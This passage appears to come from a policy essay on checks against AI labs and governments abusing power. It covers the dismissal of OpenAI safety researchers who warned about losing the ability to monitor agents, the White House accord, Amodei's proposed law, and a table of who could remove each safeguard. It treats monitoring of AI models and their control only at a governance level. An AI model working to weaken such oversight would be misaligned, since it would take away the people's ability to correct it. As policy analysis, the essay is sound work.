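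Korbak wrote that managers told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believes he was really dismissed for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said managers had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). On 8 October the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

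The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A lab has real secrets, and an inconvenient critic can also break a sensible rule. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could do harm because other employees don't know what could get them fired. In the earlier example, 100 employees each had a 1% chance of exposing a plot, so the chance that at least one would do so was 63%. If fear of dismissal halved each person's chance, the overall chance would fall to 39%.

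California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain safety employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't name private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements the law to matter well beyond the state. The OpenAI dispute would have been easier to judge with written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, or with an independent body that had access to the evidence.

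Employees may also stay silent to keep their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his when he left OpenAI in 2024 so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Few employees would do that, and the cost of speaking out rises with the company's value.

### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

The companies' voluntary promises add little independent oversight. In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It asks each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and assign an independent board committee to ensure that managers fix any problems (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

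An auditor and a board committee could restrain a chief executive if they were really independent. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. At SpaceX, the committee would come from the board, and Musk could use his votes to choose most of the directors. If those directors chose the auditor, all four layers would depend on him, much like the five people in the last column of the table.

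Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If one president chose the members, the committee would have the same weakness. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

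Dario Amodei signed the accord, but he doesn't think voluntary promises are enough. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for a law with five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the labs with access like that of employees.
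- A more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors.
- The government could block training or release if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safety.

These details come from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's main concern is AI that escapes control or helps criminals, but several of the measures would also make it harder for a small group to abuse its power. Outsiders would learn about models that a company had kept private. An on-site evaluator might notice an unexplained training run. The waiting period would matter most if AI sharply accelerated research, though a lab could still use its previous model in the meantime.

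Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It waits 14 days before using new frontier models to work on future models, except for safety research, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But the evaluators have less access than originally promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that labs are withholding some things to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that the risk assessments would be hard for a company acting in bad faith to game.

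Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar thinks it is too weak and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). An effective ban would leave no such system for a small group to misuse, but someone would still have to enforce it.

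Other critics call the labs' campaign for safety rules "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this charge against the September accord. If Congress turned the accord into law, the law would consist of rules that the signatories had written and already followed, and smaller rivals would have to pay to catch up. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

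The charge applies more to the accord than to Amodei's plan. His waiting period would hold back Anthropic's own best models, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Still, compliance costs burden a rich company less. Costs of $20 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue of $35 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a rival that took in $100 million. Exempting companies until they approach the frontier would help small ones, though they would face the costs just as they became serious competitors.

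Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker, which quotes him, is a partisan outlet, but the objection is good. An agency that can block any model is another small group, and the June order against Anthropic showed that officials can use such power without giving reasons. A law could require officials to explain a block in writing and a court to review it quickly. It could also require two separate agencies to agree before blocking a model for long, though this would cause some delay when the danger was real.

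### Who could remove each check?

A check is of little use against somebody who can switch it off.

| Check | Who could remove or weaken it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders voting as a group | The founders, if five of the seven leave |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees together, or trustees who leave seats empty |
| OpenAI's foundation | Its own directors, but the attorneys general would have to agree to some changes |
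| Refusals by a model | Whoever controls its training, or anyone who obtains the weights |
| Shared access to models | The company, or a government that orders it to stop, unless a law or contract prevents this |
| Staff who speak out | Managers, by dismissing them or by replacing them with AI |
| The White House accord | Any company that ignores it |
| Amodei's plan, if it became law | Congress and the president by repealing it, or officials by not enforcing it |

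Many of these removals could have the same cause. A chief executive with a compliant board could order staff to retrain a model, dismiss the researchers who objected and end outside access within a week. A president could appoint officials who didn't enforce the law. Together, they could remove most of the safeguards in the table.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many protections while seizing power. But a leader can't unilaterally remove government oversight, or contract terms that technology enforces. Other checks are harder to abolish if they impose little burden and most people understand why they exist. They may also deter leaders who would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. Removing a check in public warns everyone else, which is a reason to prefer checks that can't lapse quietly. The trust's board majority lapsed quietly when a seat stayed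 empty.

Leaders have some reason to accept such limits now, while none of them can be sure of ending up in control. But the president can veto a law that would restrain the presidency. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that protection for AI whistleblowers could attract that many, but thinks it would be much harder to win them over to a strong general AI law.
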